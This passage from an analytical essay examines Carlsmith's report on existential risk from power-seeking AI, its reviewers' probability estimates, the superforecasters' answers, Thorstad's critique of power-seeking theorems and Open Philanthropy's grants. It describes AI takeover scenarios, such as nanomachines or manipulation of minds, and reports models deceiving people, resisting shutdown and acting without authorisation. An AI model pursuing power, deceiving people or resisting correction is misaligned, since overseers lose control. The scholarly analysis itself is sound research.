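Halving any one of the probabilities halves the total. Raising either of the two that he set at 40% can increase the total most, because those two have the most room to rise.

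| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility by 2070 falls to 10% | 0.8% |
| Feasibility by 2070 rises to 100% | 7.9% |
| Difficulty of building safe systems rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| That difficulty and disempowerment both fall to 20% | 1.3% |
| That difficulty and disempowerment both rise to 80% | 20.6% |

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative, and hoped they would at least help people see where they disagreed.

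The 5% leaves out some routes to the same disaster. A dangerous system might escape from a laboratory before anyone decided to use it, for instance, or someone might build one out of curiosity. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for these cases. He also knew of the worry, which Yudkowsky later pressed against him, that a long list of premises can make an event look too unlikely. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises:

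- He kept the 65% chance that such systems will be feasible.
- He gave a 35% chance that safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. This is a little below his earlier 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives.
- He gave a 20% chance that the unsafe ones will then disempower humanity, with catastrophic results.

These multiply to about 4.6%. Carlsmith did not think the agreement proved much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

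He also had two broader doubts. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and such specific forecasts are usually wrong. And he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

### The revision of 2022 and later versions

In May 2022, Carlsmith said in a note added to the report that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reasons and left the six original probabilities unchanged. Readers therefore cannot tell which premises he had changed his mind about, although the report was meant to show people exactly where they disagree.

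Shorter timelines may partly explain why Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10%, since Cotra brought her own forecast forward three months later. But even if the systems he describes were certain to be feasible by 2070, his other figures would give only 7.9%. An earlier arrival would also leave more time before 2070 for things to go wrong, which could raise the probabilities of some later premises. Alternatively, he may have become more pessimistic about safety. Raising both of the 40% figures to 56% would bring the total just above 10%.

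A shorter version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, followed in 2023. That October, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* rearranged the argument to make it easier to compare with evidence. Carlsmith's premise about safe systems combines faulty objectives with power-seeking. The review separates the two claims, so that evidence of faulty objectives does not automatically count as evidence of power-seeking.

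Philosophers have continued to work on the argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad cites Carlsmith, Dung (2024), and Ngo and Bales as sources for the concern. In the more recent *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version of it strong enough to support the argument.

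## What reviewers disputed in the power-seeking report

Thorstad's doubts about the argument go back to 2021, when he reviewed Carlsmith's draft for Open Philanthropy. He is one of twelve reviewers whose comments are public. Ten of the reviews came out in December 2021, and Open Philanthropy added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in the same form.

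Most reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises and for the whole sequence. Some also published their exchanges with Carlsmith. For example, Nate Soares (2021) of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, included Carlsmith's replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | over 77% | Society will respond so badly that a moderately hard technical problem is enough to cause disaster |
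| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | 65% | There may be no useful warnings, and people would respond poorly to any they got |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 30% | The report should ask how humanity could reach a safe position when many groups can build AI |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 12% | It neglects the balance of power between safe and unsafe AI, and people who hand over power willingly |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 9% | It treats the decision to use a risky system as a rational weighing of costs and benefits |
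| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 3.5% | People have a better chance of avoiding very damaging failures |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 2% | Such AI is further off, and learning to build it may involve learning to control its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer on an AI research team | 2% | Small failures will teach people to prevent large ones |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, researcher | 0.5% | People could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily |
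| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy in practice to train systems that do not seek power |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | under 0.001% | It ignores how human misuse of AI might provide the warnings |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | It offers too little argument that AI would seek power, and permanent disempowerment is unlikely |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The median is about 3%, a little below Carlsmith's 5%.

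Most of the spread comes from two premises. Soares mainly used a three-premise version of the argument, but he also gave quick estimates for all six premises, so his figures can be compared with Thorstad's.

| Premise | Soares | Thorstad | Soares's figure divided by Thorstad's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 85% | 75% | 1.1 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 100% | 20% | 5 |
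| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 95% | 30% | 3 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 100% | 98% | 1 |

Thorstad and Soares disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and how likely failures are to lead to permanent disempowerment. Together, these two disagreements account for a factor of 171,000 in the gap between their overall risk estimates. They hardly differ on when the technology will arrive.

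Without Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, the estimates run from 0.4% to 77%, a little over two orders of magnitude, and no single premise accounts for most of the spread. Garfinkel, for instance, gave a lower probability than Soares for every premise. His 0.4% is lower than the single-digit percentage he gave Hear This Idea in 2023, but the 2023 figure covered any AI catastrophe this century.

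### Whether people would correct dangerous systems

Aschenbrenner thought a misbehaving system would face many obstacles. Other AI systems would compete with it, people would control the computers it needed, and defenders would have better security and AI of their own. He expected people to regain control unless progress was sudden or many systems deceived people in concert over a long period. He put the chance that a trillion-dollar failure would lead to permanent disempowerment at 20%, half Carlsmith's figure. If people were disempowered, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 50%, because he thought the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might be better than human ones.

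The anonymous engineer expected people to step in earlier, and gave a trillion-dollar failure only a 10% chance, the lowest of any reviewer, but put the chance that such a failure would end in disempowerment at 90%. These figures make sense together if people normally learn what to fix from small failures, because a huge failure would then mean that this had not worked. The engineer also disputed Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, arguing that far fewer people and companies will be able to build advanced AI than can emit greenhouse gases, so AI developers should be easier to regulate.

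Soares did not expect such lessons to come in time. He thought a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so developers could easily go from harmless systems to fatal ones without a serious accident in between. He argued that small improvements in the quality of thinking can make a large difference to what it achieves. For example, he said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

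Carlsmith found that example fairly persuasive but doubted the general claim. The first powered aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and engineers took years to build one that could cross the Atlantic. An AI that could almost design a dangerous technology might likewise do something noticeable first.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how people would respond to a warning. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning about biological risks and predicted that governments would still not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. He wrote that only a handful of academics were defending that research, while enormous business interests would defend AI. Carlsmith found this "fairly compelling", but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million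 people before governments stopped it by shutting down the internet. He thought countries would then ban the research and might threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares accepted that such a disaster might be enough, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be capable of exactly that much harm and no more.

So part of the seeming disagreement about politics is about how smoothly AI will improve. Nanda suggested adding a separate premise about warnings, which would have made this easier to see. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on expecting useful warnings, and that there were many ways they could fail to come.

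### Whether power-seeking would end in disempowerment

Levinstein thought Carlsmith had paid too little attention to the advantages people would have even over a more intelligent opponent, including help from AI systems that worked as intended. But he also raised the possibility that people might simply give AI the power, which would make the outcome harder to prevent. Tarsney found it plausible that in some of these scenarios people should have handed over power but had not. Levinstein and Tarsney both put the chance of disempowerment at 50%, higher than Carlsmith had.

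Carlsmith and Soares discussed how much an AI takeover would depend on the technologies the AI could use. Soares's main example was a system that designs microscopic machines, has people make the parts without knowing what they are for, and releases the machines to kill everyone at once. Carlsmith said that takeover scenarios were harder to construct without such machines, engineered diseases or an unlimited ability to hack, and that an AI with only persuasion, money and conventional weapons would face much more resistance. Soares replied that an AI could also directly manipulate human minds and use undiscovered physical effects, and that these means were easily enough for a takeover.

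Nobody can rule out an undiscovered technology or assign it a well-founded probability. Thorstad gave this premise 0.5% and Soares gave it 95%, partly because they differed in how much they were willing to assume about what an AI might invent.

### Whether a system that plans would seek power

Garfinkel wanted Carlsmith to explain what planning contributes to the danger and whether it matters if a system consists of separate parts. He was sceptical of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that links planning to power-seeking. He also distrusted the comparison with human evolution and arguments that rely heavily on the idea that an AI has "objectives". He gave only a 15% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build.

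Wallace suspected that nobody could build such capable planners without understanding how their goals work. He also doubted that developers would use anything as crude as training data to teach an AI its goals. So far developers still do much of this through training, though Wallace was talking about more advanced systems.

Soares thought that any system able to design a complicated working machine must already be a planner. In his example, developers train a model to predict the positions of all the atoms in an enzyme, but the design depends on only a few of them, where the enzyme reacts with other molecules. He thought a system that concentrates on those few atoms must be choosing what to think about based on the result it is meant to bring about.

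Carlsmith partly agreed, but asked whether such planning has to extend to other matters. A squirrel stores nuts for the winter without taking every other step that would help it survive. AlphaStar uses clever strategies in StarCraft but cannot apply them outside the game. If an AI could design useful machines in the same limited way, its skill would not make it seek power. Soares said that building such an AI would be the best way known to save the world if it worked, but he did not expect it to.

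He also argued that the technical problem only had to take longer to solve than the time between the first sufficiently capable AI and someone's reckless use of one. It did not have to be extraordinarily difficult. He compared the thought that "maybe it won't be very hard to align these things" to a programmer's hope that new code will have no bugs. He gave the example of evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented condoms.

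Carlsmith did not think this applied much to developers who were deliberately watching for such failures. He expected them to have years of experience with similar systems, and to release new systems in limited settings where they could see what went wrong. He also allowed that AI systems might just do what their developers train them to do.

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad turned his complaint about instrumental convergence into a detailed criticism. He argued that its defenders move between three claims:

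- **Goal realization:** power would make many different agents more likely to achieve their goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many are likely to seek so much that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument needs the third, but Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly support the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most would not enjoy it.

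Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and economics, made a similar argument in 2024. He said that an AI with unusual goals might do better to get rich by working and trading than to try to overthrow governments, even if it could overthrow them. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that his report gave too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face before it tried to take power.

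*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view. It compares goals to destinations, since drivers going to many different places almost all have to stop for fuel. It argues that an extremely capable AI with strange goals would be dangerous even if it had no wish to hurt anyone, because it would be indifferent to people. Thorstad's bank example does not answer this argument, since an indifferent agent has no scruples to hold it back. The dispute is therefore about whether training would leave an AI with enough concern for people.

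Thorstad grants that training will leave some faults. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm. He thinks the usual examples of misalignment are much less severe. In one, an agent that lost points for each dry tomato plant it saw learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. These were simple systems, and he expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems become more capable and train in more varied settings.

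Thorstad also tried an example of his own on the language model GPT-4o. He told it to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could tell what a person giving that instruction would want, but much weaker evidence about how an AI would act if it had the power. As Thorstad notes, a system with dangerous aims would have no reason to reveal them.

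Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

**Power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over possible rewards of (best total reward from s − reward in s)**

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values the future. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a particular sense, states with more options give an agent more power under most reward functions.

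For example, an agent might be able to shut down for good or enter a room with two states, where it can stay in either for as long as it likes. It cares almost entirely about the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two states. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers to keep running in the other four. With more states in the room, shutdown would have the highest reward in a smaller share of the assignments.

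Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 102. If we can predict what an AI will do by counting states, developers can make it safe by offering it Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, we can learn little from the number of states about whether it would resist shutdown.

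He also argues that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that listing other ways those rewards could have been arranged doesn't show which arrangement training will produce. He adds that resistance to shutdown matters mainly once an AI is already trying to do something catastrophic, since it helps explain why people could not stop the AI but doesn't explain why it would try.

These are strong objections to using the theorem as a forecast. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because he had treated instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about the systems developers would actually train. The distinction between the three claims is a more serious problem for his argument. But finding a gap in the argument for danger does not give Thorstad evidence of safety. To justify the 0.1% he gave in his review, he would need positive reasons to be almost certain that safe systems will not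 be much harder to build, and his observations about the moral understanding of language models are too weak for that.

### A chain of failures or a chain of successes

Soares thought the form of Carlsmith's argument pushed the final probability down, because people who want to seem reasonable tend to give each uncertain step a probability near 50%. Six such steps give about 1 in 64, or 1.6%, while three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lay between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected how many steps Carlsmith had chosen. Yudkowsky later accused Carlsmith of this "multiple stage fallacy".

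The multiplication itself is valid. Suppose a disaster requires three failures, and society is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each failure has a 90% chance in a careless society and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who doesn't know which society they live in should give each failure, considered separately, a 50% chance. But once the first failure has happened, they have good evidence that society is careless.

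| | Considered separately | If the earlier failures have happened |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 50% | 50% |
| Second failure | 50% | 82% |
| Third failure | 50% | 89% |
| All three | 12.5% | 36.5% |

The correct answer is 36.5%, the product of the figures in the last column. Multiplying the figures in the middle column gives 12.5%, about a third of that. If the three failures had no common cause, the two columns would be identical and 12.5% would be correct. Carlsmith gave the example of someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The low product is correct for that prediction.

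Carlsmith had asked for the kind of figures in the last column. It is harder to tell whether he and his reviewers raised their later figures enough. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. Soares's own quick figures came to 69%, below the 77% he had reached with three premises, and he took this as a sign that he had not raised the later ones enough.

In his one concession on this point, Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising his fifth premise, because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also tend to be worlds in which people cannot stop it. Doubling the probability of that premise from 40% to 80% would bring his overall estimate to about 10%. He raised his estimate to "more than 10%" in May 2022, but did not say that this was the reason.

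A product of probabilities can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith thought the omitted routes accounted for less than half of the total risk. If so, including them would less than double his estimate.

Soares also complained that Carlsmith had set out only disaster as a chain of conditions. He offered a chain for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who wanted to seem reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same caution leads to a 77.5% chance of disaster.

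Carlsmith found the example helpful but said that its force depended almost entirely on whether humanity needs all three conditions. A research community that was not very competent might still solve the problem if it were easy, and people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. Soares's chain leaves out these routes to survival, much as a chain of steps to disaster can leave out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith also thought that any disaster would require at least two or three of the steps in his own argument, since someone has to build the AI and people then have to fail to control it.

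Lifland reached a similar criticism by thinking about board games, in which players look for positions from which they are likely to win. He wanted Carlsmith to ask how humanity could reach a position where nobody was likely to release a dangerous system. That question makes it harder to overlook how many groups might release one. If each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of doing so, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. Carlsmith replied that a good future depends on many things outside his subject, such as whether people misuse safe AI. Lifland answered that even someone who only wants to avoid catastrophe needs to know which situations would be stable enough.

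Kokotajlo based his argument on the fact that people disagree about the risk. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the pessimists are right, and takes them to mean a 90% risk from advanced AI, should put the overall risk at 9% or more if such AI is built. Applying the same method to Thorstad's view changes the estimate much less, because even complete confidence in him would remove only the few per cent that Carlsmith started with.

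### The superforecasters' answers

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to 21 superforecasters, some of whom specialized in AI. They answered nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with an extra question about whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a different answer from a direct estimate.

The superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of changes in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's final answers. The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's figures and with medians calculated from the twelve public reviews. For Soares's review, the calculation uses his quick figures. One reviewer gave no figure for the third premise, and another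 gave none for the sixth.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Twelve reviewers | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 65% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 73% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 57% | 5% |
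| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **about 3%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They expected people to build these systems and to find safe ones harder to make, but they also expected people to limit the damage. They differed most from him on the fifth premise, where their figure was an eighth of his. The sixth is partly an ethical question about whether a world run by AI could be good, and forecasting skill helps little with that.

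Their medians for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%, but the median of their direct estimates was 1%. The multiple stage fallacy would produce a gap like this, but the gap doesn't prove the fallacy, because the medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median overall estimate. The twelve reviewers' medians instead multiply to about 14%, far above their median overall estimate of about 3%, because several reviewers gave a very low figure for just one or two premises.

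The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance that AGI outside human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. The 40% is compatible with their 80% for the first premise because Carlsmith's systems need not be as general as AGI.

### Evidence since the reviews

In October 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of faulty goals. It found strong evidence that systems exploit badly stated goals. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent circled, hitting targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. The evidence that systems learn the wrong goal from good training was weaker. Several of the researchers interviewed for the review said their concern came mostly from conceptual arguments, the kind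 Thorstad attacks.

Since then, researchers have observed models deceiving people and resisting shutdown in artificial tests, and in 2026 developers disclosed incidents in which AI agents did things people had not authorised. This evidence is much more relevant to some premises than to others.

The spread of AI agents supports the first two premises. Companies are building systems that plan and act for hours at a time, so Thorstad's 20% estimate for strong incentives now looks too low, though today's agents may not meet Carlsmith's full definition. Forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner would also raise some reviewers' overall estimates substantially. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that systems meeting Carlsmith's definition would be feasible by 2070. If he used Carlsmith's 65% instead and kept his other figures, his overall estimate would rise from about 2% to 11%.

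On the third premise, the incidents show that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. They also weaken Thorstad's inference from GPT-4o's answer, since a model can describe the right behaviour and still act differently. The 2023 review had already cited an experiment that counts against his expectation that more capable systems will make fewer such mistakes. When researchers gave agents a badly stated goal, the more capable agents departed further from what was intended, sometimes suddenly. But the premise is that safe systems will be *much* harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and current systems' failures do not show how hard those failures will be to fix.

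Nothing so far has caused close to the trillion dollars of damage described in the fourth premise. An agent that gains unauthorized access to finish a task is seeking power in Carlsmith's sense if a fault in its objectives causes this behavior. The behavior supports what Thorstad calls goal pursuit, but such an agent is still very different from one that would disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

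The incidents are also the small failures that the optimists expected, so they are a first test of the dispute about warnings behind the fifth premise. Aschenbrenner and the anonymous engineer would expect developers to learn from them and build systems that misbehave less. Soares predicted that developers would retrain a misbehaving system until the visible signs disappeared, without fixing the cause. Both predictions imply fewer reported incidents, so a fall would show which side was right only if developers could also find out why the systems had changed.

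## Whether the reports and reviews changed beliefs or grants

For most of the reports, Open Philanthropy looked for reviewers in the field closest to the question. No single field fit the power-seeking report, so its reviewers were philosophers, AI safety researchers, forecasters and technical people.

| Report | Who commented | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman on economic history, 2020 | No outside reviewers | Davidson reused much of the analysis in a report that economists did review |
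| Carlsmith on the brain, 2020 | More than thirty experts, mostly neuroscientists, during the research | Carlsmith used their judgments in his estimates |
| Cotra on biological anchors, draft of 2020 | Machine learning researchers, her colleague Roodman and later Jennifer Lin | She kept the weighted average that Roodman had criticised |
| Davidson on past research efforts, 2021 | Two philosophers, a computer scientist and an economist | He kept his simple model and explained why |
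| Davidson on explosive growth, 2021 | Economists and Garfinkel | He conceded that one objection weakened his argument from history |
| Carlsmith on power-seeking, draft of 2021 | Twelve public reviewers, one private reviewer and 21 superforecasters | He raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% without giving a reason |

Readers often waited a long time for the reviews. The first ten reviews of Carlsmith's power-seeking report came out eight months after he released his draft, and the superforecasters' answers took thirty months. Roodman's comments on Cotra's model took twenty-nine months. By then Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had argued about the model in public, and Cotra had brought her median forward by ten years. A reader who wondered in 2020 whether the anchors should be averaged had no way of knowing that one of Cotra's colleagues had already objected.

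The effects of the reviews are also hard to trace, partly because Cotra and Carlsmith released their reports as drafts and announced their new estimates separately. Readers therefore cannot tell which objections the two rejected and which they would have accepted in a final version. Carlsmith's note came five months after the first reviews and did not mention them, though they may well have influenced him.

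### Advice from inside the programme

Some criticism probably changed the reports before publication, where outsiders could not see it. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022), Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, recommends sending people "early, scrappy drafts" and asking for comments on both the direction and the substance of the work. He particularly recommends asking people who have already completed a similar investigation. An author who follows this advice may correct many mistakes early, but will hear mostly from people who already think the method can work.

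He also told researchers to address the big question directly and give a numerical answer, even one that was "unjustified in many ways" and would need revising. He advised them to limit the time they spent on polish and on side issues unlikely to change the answer much. He wanted people who cared more about helping a decision than about following their own curiosity. This advice suits a funder that has to decide soon. It also explains why academic reviewers objected to so much, since they expect an author to justify each step before going on to the next.

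Muehlhauser counted about 1,185 pages, including appendices, in the five reports on timelines and growth, and about 90 in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking. He thought single papers of under 100 pages usually added little to the understanding of AI strategy, because they could not be thorough enough to persuade people or support later work. He preferred projects that took one to five years of full-time research. His example was Saif Khan's series of papers on the computer chip supply chain. After five papers, Muehlhauser could not tell whether Khan was making progress, but around the eighth he could see that Khan had examined most of the important premises.

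A reader replied that Khan's series was a better argument for short papers. Khan had published his work in pieces, so others could criticise each one and he could decide later whether a long report was worthwhile. Muehlhauser agreed this was possible, but said it almost never worked when different authors built on one another's short papers, because each lacked the background knowledge the others had picked up. The reader's point still matters for review, because few outsiders can check a report of several hundred pages, and by the time they see it the author has made most of the choices they might dispute.

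### Signed reviews and anonymous ones

Readers of the power-seeking reviews can see that one reviewer put the risk at over 77% and another at one in five million. They can also read both sides of an unresolved argument in Soares and Carlsmith's published exchange. Journal readers see only the papers that survive review, so they don't learn how much the referees disagreed, and they rarely see the author's replies.

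Most of the reviewers signed their work, so outsiders can see how much the result depends on whom Open Philanthropy asked. Five of the twelve (Soares, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Nanda and Garfinkel) worked on AI safety, governance or forecasting. Their median estimate was 30%, compared with 2% for the other seven. A different choice of reviewers could have moved the overall median a long way, so the twelve are not a substitute for a poll of experts.

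A journal editor normally chooses referees without input from the author's employer, and can reject the paper. Anonymity also lets a referee be blunt about the work of someone who might later fund them. An economist kept a review of Carlsmith's report out of the public set, apparently for privacy, so outsiders can't tell whether it was harsh or friendly. The two reviewers who withheld their names both gave estimates below the median. That might mean sceptics were less willing to be publicly associated with the subject, but three people are too few to show it, and Thorstad gave the lowest estimate under his own name.

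### Grants before and after the reports

The first reports appeared in 2020, too late to explain Open Philanthropy's first large commitments to AI. The organization made AI a major priority in 2016 and then gave $30 million to OpenAI. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* dates that grant to 2016, while a participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* dates it to 2017.

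The reports could still have influenced later grants. Karnofsky had said in 2020 that the investigations would be crucial to dividing up Open Philanthropy's capital, and its spending on AI has since grown enormously. But ChatGPT also came out in that period and changed many people's minds about AI, so the growth is not good evidence that the reports had an effect.

Better evidence would link a report to a particular decision about grants, as Muehlhauser does for his 2017 report on consciousness and moral patienthood. He says it helped Open Philanthropy decide to extend its animal welfare grants to fish. In the long discussion of Yudkowsky's charge that mistaken beliefs had controlled the funding, nobody named an AI grant that one of the later reports had started, stopped or made larger.

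Yudkowsky had asked whether people who expected AI sooner and thought it riskier had ever controlled substantial grants. Shah, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, partly agreed with the criticism. He thought a median of thirty years and a 10% risk of ruin were reasonable figures if one had to attribute beliefs to the whole organisation in about 2020. But he did not think those figures had much effect on its grants for technical research. He argued that funders nearly always prefer to act on the possibility that AI will come soon and be dangerous, because they are more likely to make a difference in that case.

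Suppose a funder sees a 10% chance that AI will arrive within fifteen years and a 90% chance that it will come later. A dollar spent now does ten times as much good if AI arrives early, because there will be no time to do the work later. The expected value of that dollar is 0.1 × 10 = 1 if it goes to preparing for early arrival, and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it goes to preparing for late arrival. The funder should therefore spend its next dollar on early arrival, even though it thinks early arrival is unlikely. Preparing for late arrival would be better only if the chance of early arrival were below 1 in 11.

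Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research went further than Shah. He believed that Open Philanthropy had planned most of its AI safety funding around AI arriving sooner and being more dangerous than Yudkowsky thought it assumed. He thought a funder that assumed AI was more than thirty years away and less than 10% likely to end in ruin would have made very different grants. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a 10% chance of AI arriving within twenty years had raised the priority of the cause. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had supported only some of his claims and had offered no similar evidence about estimates of risk.

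Karnofsky also replied, saying that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He compared himself to a trader, who must decide whether to buy a stock and how to limit losses but doesn't need a full probability distribution for its future price. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently.

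He also doubted that the people who forecast the earliest dates would have spent the money better. He remembered many of them wanting more aggressive funding of AI safety research and less effort on policy. Some measured success by the amount of money spent. He did not wish he had followed that advice, even if AGI was only a year away.

These replies are recollections, mostly from people who worked with Open Philanthropy or received money from it. The 2016 post is the best evidence because Karnofsky wrote it before anyone knew how fast AI would improve. But if the replies are right, the reports also mattered less. A funder that only needs to know whether transformative AI is likely enough to arrive early to be worth planning for has little use for a median of 2050. Cotra's model may have reassured Open Philanthropy that the chance by 2036 was above 10%, but Karnofsky already believed that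 in 2016.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky did not think preparation for early arrival settled the matter. In his comparison with a sinking ship, the man in the expensive suit could also tell passengers to prepare in case the ship sank sooner. Whether that helped would depend on what they would have done without him, and Yudkowsky suspected they would have listened to the warnings at least as much. He thought that only ChatGPT had made people pay attention, and that Open Philanthropy's reputation then held back the more urgent view. Shlegeris answered that the man in the comparison would also have to be one of the main people preparing for an early sinking.

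Yudkowsky also distrusted the grantees. He expected a funder to select researchers who shared its outlook, and researchers to know which opinions would keep them funded, though he had no estimate of how much each effect mattered. Shah remembered Open Philanthropy trying to avoid this. A staff member had frustrated him by refusing to give an opinion, because they did not want grantees to adopt the funder's beliefs. Soares's review is also evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Soares's organization, MIRI, had received grants from Open Philanthropy, but he still told the funder that the danger was more than ten times as great as Carlsmith had estimated.

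One of the few specific grants in the discussion went to MIRI. A participant recalled from Open Philanthropy's own account that it could have given anywhere from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest amount because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same participant had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its credibility, but this is rumour. If the recollection is right, concern about reputation affected the size of a grant more directly than any forecast in the reports is known to have done.

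### Private disagreement and public deference

Several participants said that people at and around Open Philanthropy had disagreed with the published figures. One had thought Carlsmith's paper "silly at the time" and believed that most people working on the relevant grants put the risk higher. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Carlsmith's original estimate had been 5%. Karnofsky said in 2025 that he had held his 2022 view for most of the period in dispute.

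The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that people close to Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's model predicted. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, described an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight people, including himself, at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034, sixteen years before Cotra's. Another participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. The speakers took early dates seriously but did not want to say so in public, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without also concluding that it was dangerous.

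This evidence weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the published beliefs controlled the grants. It strengthens his complaint about publicity, because outsiders could read Cotra's estimate of 2050 and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% but not the forecasts that some insiders found more convincing. Yudkowsky said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled Cotra's estimate as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

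Open Philanthropy warned that the reports gave their authors' own views. But in the rules of its 2023 essay contest, it said that its published work on AI "broadly represents the views of the panel" of staff who would judge the entries. Karnofsky also used Cotra's work to persuade outsiders. In a March 2022 email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published as Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he compared the disputes over her model to those among climate scientists. He argued that intricate disagreements over details were no reason to discount the broad picture.

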